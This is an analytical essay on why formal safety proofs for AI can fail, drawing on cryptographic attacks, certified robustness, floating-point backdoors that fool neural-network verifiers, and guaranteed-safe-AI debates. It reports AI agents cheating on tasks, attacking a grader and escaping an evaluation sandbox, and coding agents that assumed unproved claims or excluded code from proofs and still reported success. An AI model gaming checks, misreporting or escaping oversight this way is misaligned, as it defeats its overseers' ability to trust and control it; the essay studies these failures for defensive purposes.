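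Improving the proved bound from one in a billion to one in a trillion would lower the total by less than a billionth, whereas halving the doubt about omitted channels would lower it from 8.5% to 6%. A developer with these doubts should therefore examine the machine instead of working further on the theorem.

The formula also works backwards from a risk people will accept. If they will accept a one in a million risk of harm, and the chance of a failed premise is 8.5%, then the chance that a failed premise leads to harm must be below one in 85,000. Ord and colleagues did a similar calculation for the Large Hadron Collider. They assumed a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and only a one in 10,000 chance that the collider's safety report was flawed. The chance that the Earth would be destroyed if the report was flawed then had to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument that it was.

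When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument could in principle lower that estimate, but almost every other possible value is higher. Ord and colleagues also allowed for the chance that they were wrong themselves. Even if there were a 90% chance of that, and that readers should take the report's figure at face value, the estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

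### What cryptography's record can predict

The statistical version of the argument is an attempt to estimate P(some premise fails) from experience. Its best form treats cryptography as a favourable case for proofs. *Formalization of security* (2026) describes cryptography as arguably the part of secure systems "with the strongest mathematical guarantees". Cryptographers also choose their own problems and can write most of their definitions in a page or two. If proofs are unreliable even in cryptography, it would be surprising if they were more reliable for AI.

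This is a good reason not to put the doubt near zero, but it isn't enough to tell whether the doubt should be 1% or 30%, partly because nobody has a reliable count of how many security proofs have held up. Systems that broke despite their proofs also get more attention than those that keep working.

Rough error rates are available for other fields. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers per 100,000, but Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model that put the rate at 0.1% to 1% if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flawed papers is presumably higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though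 the calculations are simple and mistakes can be fatal.

Only some of this carries over to alignment proofs. Each step in an argument on paper adds a chance of error. Ord and colleagues looked at a safety analysis of about 30 steps for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an American accelerator. With one chance in 10,000 of a mistake at each step, the whole analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. In 2005 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, pointed out that a formal proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, if the formal system is consistent. This assumes a sound proof checker. Where one is available, the rate of slips in handwritten security proofs is weak evidence about the reasoning in an alignment proof. The record on bad definitions and missing channels is still relevant, because a checker does not test for either.

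The RHIC analysis also shows that a failed argument can have a true conclusion, so counting every broken proof as a broken system would overestimate the harm. The analysis put the chance that the collider would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, later a co-author of *Provably Safe Systems*, found a flaw in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original.

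The record of flawed security proofs should become more relevant as AI research borrows cryptography's methods. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) plans to define security for AI agents with the kind of game that cryptographers use for encryption. Theorems about such games would depend on the game describing the attacker properly, and a number of security proofs went wrong because their games didn't.

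### An attacker that looks for the gap

The adversarial version of the argument concerns P(harm | some premise fails). In many fields, such as particle accelerator safety, an engineer can hope that a flaw never matters because nothing is searching for it. But Tegmark and Omohundro warn about unproved safety properties because they expect a malicious AGI, or one that a malicious person controls, to exploit any flaw it finds.

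The July breach is some evidence for this. The agents found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them one after another. According to OpenAI's report, most of the agents had already obtained the answer to their task by cheating. They also attacked the grader, the program that scored their work, before anything else. Kang and Kim describe the agents as running a simple loop. A statistical model proposes an attack, a computer runs it, and the loop keeps whatever works. A better model finds more of the existing flaws for the same effort. The chance that a gap leads to harm therefore rises as AI systems become more capable.

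The claim "will find whatever gap exists" is still too strong. The cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies disclosed in December 2026 had existed all along, while people relied on the affected standards. A search with a limited budget can miss gaps. Some gaps are also useless to an attacker, such as a mistake in the proof of a true statement. In July, OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks and switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. Their behavior shows what such agents can do when they try to break in, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would try unprompted.

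The defender can run the same search. Kang and Kim note that the defender's testers may find an unsafe program's flaw before an attacker does. The safe assumption for a developer is that a highly capable AI could find any gap in a proof about it, so P(harm | some premise fails) should be far above the one in a thousand that Ord and colleagues used in their example.

### How alignment differs from cryptography

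Alignment proofs have worse prospects than security proofs for several reasons, one of which is that their goals are vaguer. "The attacker recovers the message" is easy to define, and so are many properties of ordinary software. One commenter on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of code with a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions at once, then asks how anyone would prove that a program never sends a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. The specification would have to cover every way the program might damage something else, and the proof checker doesn't contain the code of every other system.

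Another difference is that AI agents rely on learned components. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents with traditional computer systems, whose security rests on a small trusted part that behaves predictably. Many processors, for instance, can mark a region of memory as data so that the computer never runs its contents as code. In an AI agent, the trusted part often has to include a language model, which can produce different outputs from the same prompt. A model that refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time still grants it 1% of the time, which an attacker can exploit. Christodorescu and colleagues think provable defences built on such a component may be impossible.

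Hatfield-Dodds also points out that computers store a network's weights as rounded numbers, so a proof that treats them as exact real numbers is about a different network from the one the computer runs.

The adversary may also be inside the system, since a misaligned AI might look for a way around its own safety proof. The AI is also part of the environment it acts on, as Stuart Russell has stressed. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that alignment needs the "security mindset" of people who defend computers against attack. Quintin Pope disagrees in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, arguing that a model in training has no adversary in the way a computer system does, and that raising a child is a closer comparison. Pope may well be right about training, but an alignment proof matters most if training has gone wrong without anyone noticing, and by then there could be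 an adversary.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* partly addresses the risk that an AI hides something harmful in its work. The AI would have to prove that its solution is correct and that no other solution is. It could then only give that solution or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. Many useful tasks have more than one good solution, and for those the paper suggests limiting how much information the AI's choice among them can carry.

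Alignment researchers may also get no second attempt. Cryptographers learned much of what they know about bad proofs from systems that were broken and then replaced. MIRI called a self-improving AGI "world-critical" because of the stakes if it goes wrong. If one failure could leave people unable to correct the next version, alignment researchers can't count on learning this way. This applies only to the most powerful systems. A flawed proof about warehouse management software would be a nuisance, but its designers could fix it.

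However, designers may be able to choose systems that are easy to verify. Omohundro, replying to Dickson, says that nobody needs to verify software in general, because "we are *designing* our systems so that they can be verified". Kang and Kim likewise recommend building any system that contains an agent so that it has a safety proof before deployment. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for fields with a solid scientific basis and no chaotic dynamics, such as managing an electrical grid, but doesn't consider it promising for chatbots.

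The same reply describes a design that makes the theorem easier to prove. As in the self-driving car example, a simpler controller stands by as a backup to the AI. The designers prove only that, over the next couple of steps, the backup could still recover control, not that the AI will always be safe. If the AI's next moves would make recovery impossible, the backup takes over. Design choices like this could reduce the two largest doubts in the table, since a narrow task needs a simpler specification and touches fewer parts of the world.

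Verified systems are likely to be less capable. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit, verified software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. If it doesn't, developers will have a commercial reason to deploy the unverified system. Cryptography offers a precedent, since RSA became the standard without a proof like Rabin's.

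## Checking whether the specification says what was meant

To check a specification, somebody has to read the formal property and look for bad behavior that it allows. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so a computer could meet this specification and still let the thief in.

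Cryptographers learned to ask this question about their own definitions, partly because of what happened to Rabin's scheme.

### An attacker who can ask for decryptions

Rabin's theorem covers only an attacker who eavesdrops. Soon after it was published, Ron Rivest pointed out that an attacker who can also persuade the key's owner to decrypt messages can break the system. As Koblitz and Menezes (2004) explain in *Another Look at “Provable Security”*, the attacker follows the steps of Rabin's proof, using the owner in place of the imaginary device that finds square roots. A handful of requests is normally enough to factor the key, which lets the attacker read everything anyone sends the owner.

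Plain RSA has a similar weakness, but the attacker recovers only one message, not the key. The attacker multiplies a ciphertext by the encryption of a random number, asks the owner to decrypt the product, which looks unrelated to the original, and divides the random number out of the answer. The attack on Rabin's scheme reveals the key because of the property that Rabin proved. Decrypting is as hard as factoring, so an attacker who can get chosen ciphertexts decrypted can factor the modulus.

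Most people know not to decrypt messages for strangers. Koblitz and Menezes suggest that someone might still do it for a former business partner, or for an apparent customer trying to recover data after a crash. The bigger problem is that an attacker may not need the whole decryption.

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher, then at Bell Laboratories, published *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1*, which showed that an attacker could read encrypted messages by learning one bit from each request to a server. Many programs encrypted with RSA according to PKCS #1, a standard in which the sender adds random padding to the message so that the number to be encrypted always begins with the same two bytes. Web servers using SSL 3.0, a protocol for secure connections, decrypted whatever arrived and sent back an alert if the format was wrong, which gave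 the attacker that one bit.

For example, suppose the public key is 1,003 (17 × 59) and a correctly formatted message is any number from 200 to 299. The attacker has intercepted the ciphertext of 237 but doesn't know the message. With RSA, anyone can turn a ciphertext into the ciphertext of twice the message, three times the message and so on, with each result replaced by its remainder after division by 1,003. The attacker sends these to the server in order, and the server rejects them until the multiplier reaches 18. It accepts that one because 18 × 237 = 4,266, which leaves a remainder of 254. The attacker now knows that 18 times the message leaves a remainder between 200 and 299. Only 12 of the 100 possible messages do that: 234 to 239 and 290 to 295. Larger multipliers rule out more messages until only one is left.

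For a 1,024-bit key, Bleichenbacher expected the attack to take about a million requests, which is a lot but still feasible for a server to answer. The attacker also never has to complete a connection, because the server sends the alert before the step that would detect an impostor.

PKCS #1 had no security proof for Bleichenbacher's attack to refute. The attack shows that even a proof that RSA is hard to invert would not guarantee that users' messages are safe, because the server can still leak them.

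### Strengthening the definition

By 1998 cryptographers already had a definition that covered this attack. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had defined semantic security in 1984, with an attacker who only listens. Shoup's survey talk, *14 Years of Chosen Ciphertext Security*, dates the next two steps to 1990, when the attacker gained access to decryptions before seeing the target ciphertext, and 1991, when that access continued afterwards. Shoup (1998), in *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters*, describes the result as a game:

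1. The challenger creates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker submits any ciphertexts and receives their decryptions.
3. The attacker chooses two messages. The challenger secretly flips a coin, encrypts one of them and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker asks for more decryptions, of anything except that ciphertext.
5. The attacker guesses which message the challenger encrypted.

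A system is secure if no efficient attacker guesses right significantly more than half the time.

This definition also covers harms that don't look like decryption. Shoup's example is a sealed-bid auction in which the lowest bid wins. With plain RSA, a competitor can intercept Alice's encrypted bid and turn it into an encryption of a bid 10% lower, without learning the amount. An attacker who could do this would win the game by asking for the decryption of the altered bid and working out the original from it.

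To satisfy the definition, a system has to use randomness. If Alice attaches random digits to her message before squaring it in Rabin's scheme, and the digits are removed after decryption, an attacker who obtains decryptions sees only the messages, not the full square roots, so Rivest's attack fails. Random padding alone doesn't make a system secure, since PKCS #1 used it and was still insecure.

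The stronger definition took years to affect ordinary users. Shoup estimated that the first system with a proof of meeting it would have produced gigabytes of ciphertext for one short message. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a practical way to pad messages for RSA, with a heuristic argument for its security. The maintainers of PKCS #1 began moving to OAEP only after Bleichenbacher's attack, though Shoup thought they probably should have done so long before. A reader of a security proof therefore needs to know which definition it uses and whether cryptographers have already replaced that definition with a better one.

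Even the stronger definition had gaps. In the game, the attacker learns only that the challenger has rejected a ciphertext, but a real program can reject one at several stages and send a different error message for each. In 2001 James Manger used such differences to attack a version of OAEP. Another gap concerns the meaning of privacy. People want an attacker to learn nothing about the message, but proofs use a game about telling two messages apart because it is easier to work with. According to Koblitz and Menezes, nobody in the research literature considered until 2002 whether the two mean the same thing under chosen-ciphertext attack. Their later survey, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), reports that in 2009 Bellare and two colleagues found discrepancies between versions of the definition that everyone had treated as the same, even though it was about a page long and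 experts had been reading it for 18 years.

### Code that passed every proof

Software specifications can go wrong in more mundane ways. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI coding agents wrote in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for formal proof. The agents also wrote the specifications and tests. The tool GNATprove then checked 49,280 claims about the code, and all passed.

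One of the programs implemented FrodoKEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, called parameter sets. One step packs a message into a grid of numbers, and the agent's code always put two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest parameter set. GNATprove accepted the code, and for the smallest set the code passed its known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with published correct results. Only the known-answer tests for the larger sets revealed the mistake.

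Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but it may be fairer to call the specification too weak. GNATprove had proved only that the FrodoKEM program would never crash from errors such as reading outside its memory. Nobody had proved that it computed the right function, so a program that packed the wrong number of bits without crashing still satisfied everything the proof covered.

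A second case was harder to catch. SSH is a protocol for logging in to remote computers, and its standard derives each session key by hashing four items in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them, and all the proofs still passed. When Philipp's program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the initial handshake succeeded because it doesn't use the derived keys, but the first encrypted packet failed. Two copies of Philipp's program would have communicated successfully, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

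In both cases the correct answer was in a published standard, so a careful reader could have found the error by comparing two documents. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications, which would remove much of the need for this comparison. Writing the code now takes much less human time. The FrodoKEM program took about six hours of human supervision, while a similar one took a junior developer about six weeks, so a larger share of the remaining human work is in reading specifications.

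### Certificates for image classifiers

AI researchers have their own formal security property, called certified robustness. An image classifier may label a photo correctly but mislabel it after someone changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. For years, some researchers built defences against known attacks and others broke those defences. A certificate is meant to end this cycle by guaranteeing that the classifier's answer stays the same for every change up to a certain size, whatever method the attacker uses.

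Randomized smoothing is a common way to produce certificates. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If p₁ is the share of copies that get this answer and p₂ the share that get the runner-up, the certified radius is

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. In practice the system uses cautious estimates of p₁ and p₂. A larger majority gives a larger radius.

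Certified robustness means that a classifier's answer won't change under small changes to the input, but the answer may still be wrong. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a classifier that ignores its input. Suppose it answers "cat" 75% of the time and "dog" 25% of the time, whatever the picture shows. Every image then gets a certified radius of (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(0.75) − Φ⁻¹(0.25)], or about 0.67σ, even though the classifier is useless.

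An image that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate. If the system's answer for that image is wrong, the certificate guarantees that small changes won't correct it. Researchers avoid this problem in academic papers because they know the true label of each test image, but the operator of a deployed system usually doesn't.

The size of a change also depends on how it is measured. Many certificates use the ℓ₂ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the image. An attacker may care more about the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number. The second theorem in the position paper shows that a certificate of ℓ₂ radius r covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d, where d is how many numbers make up the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and the square root of that is about 388. With brightness on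 a scale from 0 to 1, a certificate of radius 1 therefore covers a change of at most 0.0026 to every number at once. The smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image is larger, at 0.0039, so the certificate doesn't cover a shift of one step in every number, which nobody would see. It may not cover a slight rotation either, since that changes a great many pixels.

Cullen and colleagues worry that certificates could become "security theater" if users take them for complete protection and drop other defences. They also warn that a published certificate helps attackers by showing them where not to look for adversarial examples.

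*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends the research. It argues that resistance to small changes is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters, and that certification ends the cycle of attack and defence for this class of changes. The two papers are compatible. A classifier must withstand invisible changes to the pixels to be safe, but it may still be unsafe for many other reasons. People can rely on the theorem as long as they read it as a statement about one kind of change and don't take "certified" to mean "secure".

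### Proving that DNA is safe

Mathematicians can at least write down a property for image classifiers, whereas the dispute over DNA synthesizers is about whether anyone could write the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want these machines to run only with a proof of safety. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Some RNA found in the gut assembles itself into rectangles, and its function is unclear. Predicting the effects of a new sequence would also take quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art.

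Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test whether their programs have the properties they want, and isn't opposed to formal verification. The talk distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and physical reality. A proof closes the gap between the specification and the implementation. For DNA, most of the difficulty is in the other two gaps, those between "harms nobody" and any formula and between the formula and a human body. This is the basis of the complaint that such proposals only move the problem around.

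Omohundro has answered objections of this kind by pointing out that the basic physics is known. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for every experiment at everyday energies, and engineers use simpler theories built on top of them to model bridges and engines reliably. That is probably true, but physics doesn't supply the specification, because its equations don't define harm. Nor can anyone in practice simulate a human body from basic physics. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single stripped-down cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has roughly 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

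Omohundro's better reply is that the synthesizer could print only sequences that carry a digital signature from a regulator or a safety committee. It then wouldn't have to work out whether a sequence is dangerous. It would only have to check the signature, which engineers know how to specify and do. Omohundro recommends the same approach for software, which is to design the system so that it can be verified.

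The narrower specification replaces "this DNA is safe for humans" with the weaker claim "somebody with authority approved this DNA", so a machine could satisfy it while printing a virus that the committee approved by mistake. An attacker could also order several harmless-looking pieces and join them later. A list of forbidden pathogens would have a different gap, since a slightly modified virus might not match any entry. But committees already review dangerous biology experiments, and a machine that enforces their decisions is much better than one that prints anything. Hatfield-Dodds is right about the original proposal, and Omohundro's version is worth building as long as nobody describes it as a proof that the DNA is safe.

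Omohundro also argues that AI systems could prove that their designs follow existing engineering rules, such as those for bridges. One critic answered that these rules work because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could probably obey every rule and still build in a fault. This is a serious problem for alignment proofs, because a specification good enough for a cooperative designer may be far too loose for an AI system searching for exceptions.

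### How to read a specification

Shoup lists four tests for a security definition: it should match people's intuition, rule out every known attack, have several natural formulations that turn out to be equivalent, and be strong enough to support proofs about larger systems built on schemes that meet it. Shoup thinks the last may be the most important. These tests also apply to AI, and together with the cases above they suggest who should read a specification and what to look for.

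| Who reads it | What they compare it with | Signs that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who wrote neither the specification nor the system | The standard, law or policy it is supposed to express | A requirement is missing, or the match holds only for the smallest case |
| Someone experienced in breaking such systems | Past attacks and accidents | A known attack would not count as a violation |
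| The people who run the real system | Everything an outsider can send to it or learn from it | Outsiders get answers, such as error messages, that the specification leaves out |
| An expert on the possible harm, such as a virologist | A list of bad outcomes, and deliberately useless or harmful designs | One of these designs passes |
| A second team that has not seen the first version | Its own specification and worked examples, written from the same source | The two versions disagree about any example |
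| Engineers who will build on the proved component | What they assume about the component | They rely on something that the specification does not promise |

Some requirements, such as "never give harmful advice", have no document to compare the specification with, so the developer has to write one in plain language first. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to find properties the humans have left out. AI systems could also do much of the reading described in the table, but an AI that wrote the specification shouldn't be its only reviewer.

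Reviewers should read the specification before anyone attempts the proof and again after every change, looking most closely at changes made after a failed proof. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some claims about its code, it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding parts of the code from the proof instead. Reviewers should compare the final specification line by line with the one people approved at the start, and ask for a reason wherever the final one is weaker.

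## Finding what the model leaves out

Even when the specification is right and the proof is correct, the real system may be able to do something the modeled one cannot. Cryptographers learned this from devices that leaked their keys even though nobody had broken the mathematics.

### How a chip gives away its key

As in the earlier example, the holder of a Rabin key decrypts by raising the ciphertext to the power (p + 1)/4 modulo each secret prime p. The exponent must be kept secret too, because anyone who learns it can multiply it by four and subtract one to get p.

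Suppose p is 43, so the exponent is 11. Real exponents are hundreds of digits long, so no chip could compute the power by multiplying by c one step at a time. Programs instead use a shortcut called square-and-multiply. The chip starts with the number 1 and reads the exponent in binary, 1011, from left to right. At each digit it squares its current number, and if the digit is 1, it then multiplies the result by c. After each of the four digits, the chip has c, c², c⁵ and c¹¹ in turn.

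On an unprotected chip, squaring and multiplying draw visibly different amounts of power. A white paper from the security company Cryptography Research (2015) includes a power recording from an RSA device, where each 1 appears as a low stretch followed by a high one, and each 0 as a low stretch alone. The chip in the example would produce low-high, low, low-high, low-high. An attacker reads this as binary 1011, which is 11, and computes 4 × 11 − 1 = 43. Dividing the public key by 43 gives the other prime.

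Rabin's theorem is still true after this attack, and factoring is still hard. In the model, the attacker has only the public key and a ciphertext, but this attacker also had an oscilloscope. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) says that designers have traditionally assumed that a device exposes nothing beyond its specified inputs and outputs.

Averaging many recordings can reveal a signal too weak to see in one. Kocher and colleagues recorded a smart card 4,000 times as it encrypted random messages with AES, a standard cipher. At one point in the computation, the power reading averaged 116.9 when one internal bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. Individual readings varied by about 10 units either way, so one recording gives little information about the bit, but averages over thousands of recordings separate the two cases clearly. That bit depends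 on only one byte of the key, so an attacker can try all 256 values of the byte and keep the one whose predictions match the recordings, then do the same for the other 15 bytes. That takes 4,096 guesses, compared with 2¹²⁸ for trying every key.

*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed how to recover a secret exponent from the total time a computer takes to process each of many known messages. In plain RSA the modulus is public, so an attacker who already knows the first few binary digits of the exponent can repeat the computation up to that point. The attacker then guesses the next digit, predicts how long that step should take for each message, and subtracts the prediction from the measured total. The subtraction makes the times vary less from message to message if the guess is right, and more if it is wrong.

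A right guess leaves only slightly less variance than a wrong one. If 127 steps are still unexplained and the time each step takes has a variance of one unit, a right guess leaves 126 units and a wrong one leaves 128. Kocher calculated that 250 measurements would identify the right guess 84% of the time, and in tests on a 1990s PC they did so in 88.5% of 2,450 comparisons. The attacker can also recover from mistakes, because after a wrong guess the later predictions stop matching the measurements.

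Random delays are a weak defence. In Kocher's example, delays a hundred times as variable as the original timings raise the number of measurements an attacker needs from 1,000 to 10 million. That is more than most attackers could collect, but far below the usual standard in cryptography. A better defence is to multiply each message by a secret random number before the computation and correct the result afterwards, so that the attacker can't predict the computation. Kocher added that even this doesn't provably prevent timing attacks.

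### Networks that change with the order of addition

The closest case in AI with good measurements is about arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that an attacker can make the network on the computer behave as differently as they like from the network in the proof. Hatfield-Dodds's objection about rounded weights matters because the two can differ this much.

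Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant binary digits. The common double-precision format has 53. Since 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54, the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. As a result, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0, but subtracting 2⁵³ before adding 1 gives 1. A neural network adds up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the software library, the chip and how many inputs the network processes at once. On parallel hardware, the order can vary from one run to the next.

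A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove properties such as certified robustness. Carefully designed verifiers account for their own rounding by calculating a lower and an upper limit for each number, then rounding the lower one down and the upper one up so that the exact value always lies between them. Szász and colleagues call such a verifier theoretically sound. It would be practically sound only if its limits also contained every answer the deployed network might give.

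To test this, the researchers took a published network that recognizes handwritten digits and added backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when triggered. The trigger was the computer the network ran on, not anything in the image. In the hardest version, one neuron adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³, then subtracts 2⁵³. In that order the result is 512, the exact answer. If the computer starts with 2⁵³ instead, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. The network classifies normally when the neuron gives 512 and wrongly when it gives 0.

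The altered networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly when the trigger was inactive and 0.11% when it was active. With the same weights and images, one network running in PyTorch on a graphics processor got 0.11% right when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% right when it processed them ten at a time.

Szász and colleagues then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations. A verifier passed if it certified none of 100 test images.

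| Trigger | Tested environments where it fired | Verifier configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit or 64-bit precision | Always, at the chosen precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues attributed the four passes in the third row to luck, because they had also proved that the verifiers' methods don't guarantee practical soundness when the order can vary. The hardest trigger never fired in the environments they tried. Someone who knew that the dangerous order would never occur could reasonably deploy that network, but they would be relying on a premise the verifier hadn't checked.

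Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would help only if the deployed network used exact arithmetic too. If the computer always adds in the same known order, a verifier can follow that order with the same precision and rounding, and the limits it computes will hold. If the order varies, the verifier has to find the worst one. Simple rules such as "largest first" don't always find it, and the researchers suspect that no efficient method exists in general. They didn't offer a verifier of their own that is sound in practice.

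These backdoors were planted, so the experiment shows what someone who controls the weights can do, not how often an honestly trained network goes wrong. An earlier paper, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020), is more informative about that. Jia and Rinard changed only the images and left the trained networks alone. They adjusted a picture's brightness until a verifier would only just certify it, then searched for a nearby picture that the running network classified differently. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same arithmetic. In 82 of the 320 cases they found a picture that the verifier had ruled out, and every implementation failed at least once. A fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

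Those pictures came from the very edge of what the verifier would accept, so a sceptic could call them artificial. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) partly answers this objection by reporting violations inside the certified radius of unaltered test images.

Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a margin, such as verifying a network for changes of up to 0.1 but promising only 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because an attacker who can alter the network can also magnify the rounding errors. They recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover. Another option is to design the network so that it matches the model exactly. If the network uses only multiples of fixed steps, and the exact results are spaced more than twice as far apart as the largest possible rounding error, then rounding to the nearest allowed value recovers the exact result whatever the order of addition. However,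 researchers know less about how to train such networks well.

### The machine is part of its environment

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, expects theorems about beneficial machines to have side channels too. Such a theorem would start by assuming that a machine has certain components, connected in a certain way to each other and to the environment. AI researchers usually separate the agent, the program that makes decisions, from the environment it acts in. Since they design the agent, they assume that it keeps the structure they gave it. They might even prove that it can never overwrite its own code in a dangerous way.

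But the program runs on a physical computer, and people can change the program. In Russell's example, a machine cannot rewrite its own code but learns to persuade humans to perform "brain surgery" on it. The proof about self-modification would still be valid, because it covers only what the program does digitally.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces this separation to traditional models of rational action, in which an agent acts on the world from outside and can model it in every detail. A real agent is inside the world, so its model has to fit inside the world too. The same seems true of the world model in guaranteed safe AI. It has to run on some computer, and it can't contain a complete copy of an environment that includes that computer, the AI and the people who operate both. Because the model always leaves something out, it is useful to ask whether the omission matters.

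Structural engineers have a good way of checking whether a result from a simplified model applies to the real object. They often begin by treating a beam as perfectly rigid, although no real beam is. They then calculate the forces on it and check that these would bend a real steel beam only very slightly. If so, the result probably carries over. But if the beam is under heavy compression, a slight bend increases the sideways force, which bends it further until it buckles, so the engineers redo the analysis with a flexible beam. Russell points out that AI researchers have very little experience of this kind with the assumptions behind their own theorems.

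Somebody can build a network in which one tiny rounding error decides every answer, even though each error is small enough to look harmless by the engineers' test. An estimate of an omitted effect's normal size can therefore be misleading if an attacker, or the AI itself, has a reason to amplify that effect.

Russell also advises researchers who can't complete a proof to change the system's design rather than add an assumption, such as that the program's code never changes. For example, they could design the system to have no incentive to modify critical parts of its code.

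### Listing the interfaces

A developer can look for omitted channels by listing every way information or influence can enter or leave the system, physical or digital, and comparing that list with the machine people will actually use. The people who wrote the proof can't do this alone. Kocher and colleagues blame many vulnerabilities on algorithm designers, programmers and hardware engineers not knowing enough about one another's work, so one group makes assumptions that aren't true of what another group built.

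The list should include everything each interface can do, as well as its purpose. In the July 2026 breach, AI agents left their evaluation environment by a path its designers had not treated as an exit.

| Interface | What models tend to assume | How to compare it with the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | It doesn't depend on secrets | Time many runs with different secrets, and check the compiled program for instructions of variable speed |
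| Power use and radiation | Nobody can measure them | Record them and look for correlations with internal values |
| Arithmetic | Numbers are exact | Run the same inputs at different precisions, on different chips and in batches of different sizes |
| Shared hardware | Other programs learn nothing | Run a spying program on the same processor |
| Network connections and helper programs, including code without a proof | They do only what they are for | Try to make them do anything else from inside the system |
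| People with access | They follow procedure | Ask what each person could change if the system talked them into it |

The comparison has to be repeated after every change, even one that looks trivial. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in Kyber, the encryption method that the US standards agency adopted as ML-KEM to resist quantum computers. The programmers of the official reference code had taken care that secrets wouldn't affect which instructions ran or which memory was read. But two parts of the code divide secret-dependent numbers by 3,329, and on many processors division takes longer for some numbers than for others, so its timing can leak information about the secrets. The leak disappears if the compiler, which turns source code into instructions for the processor, replaces the division with a multiplication, as compilers usually do when dividing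 by a fixed number.

With a common setting that makes programs smaller, a widely used compiler keeps the division, so a programmer who compiled the code without that setting could see the multiplication and wrongly conclude that the code was safe. Bernstein and colleagues recovered secret keys in all ten attempts on each of two popular processors, in under four minutes on one and two to four hours on the other. They then adapted an existing testing tool to detect such instructions automatically and ran it on more than 1,000 cryptographic programs, where it found further possible leaks. Repeating the check after each change takes little effort with a tool like this.

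An AI system should also be checked again when the number of inputs it processes together changes. Changing that number alone cut the accuracy of one of the digit classifiers from 98% to almost zero.

Nobody can show that the list is complete, just as passing more tests could not have shown that OpenAI's sandbox had no escape route. A mathematical proof of completeness would be about some model of the hardware, and that model could omit something. Checking every state of a computer's memory would not show completeness either, because those states don't include the sound the computer makes or the people around it. Kang and Kim point out that a computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle somebody could check them all, but real computers have billions of bits, which makes this impossible in practice.

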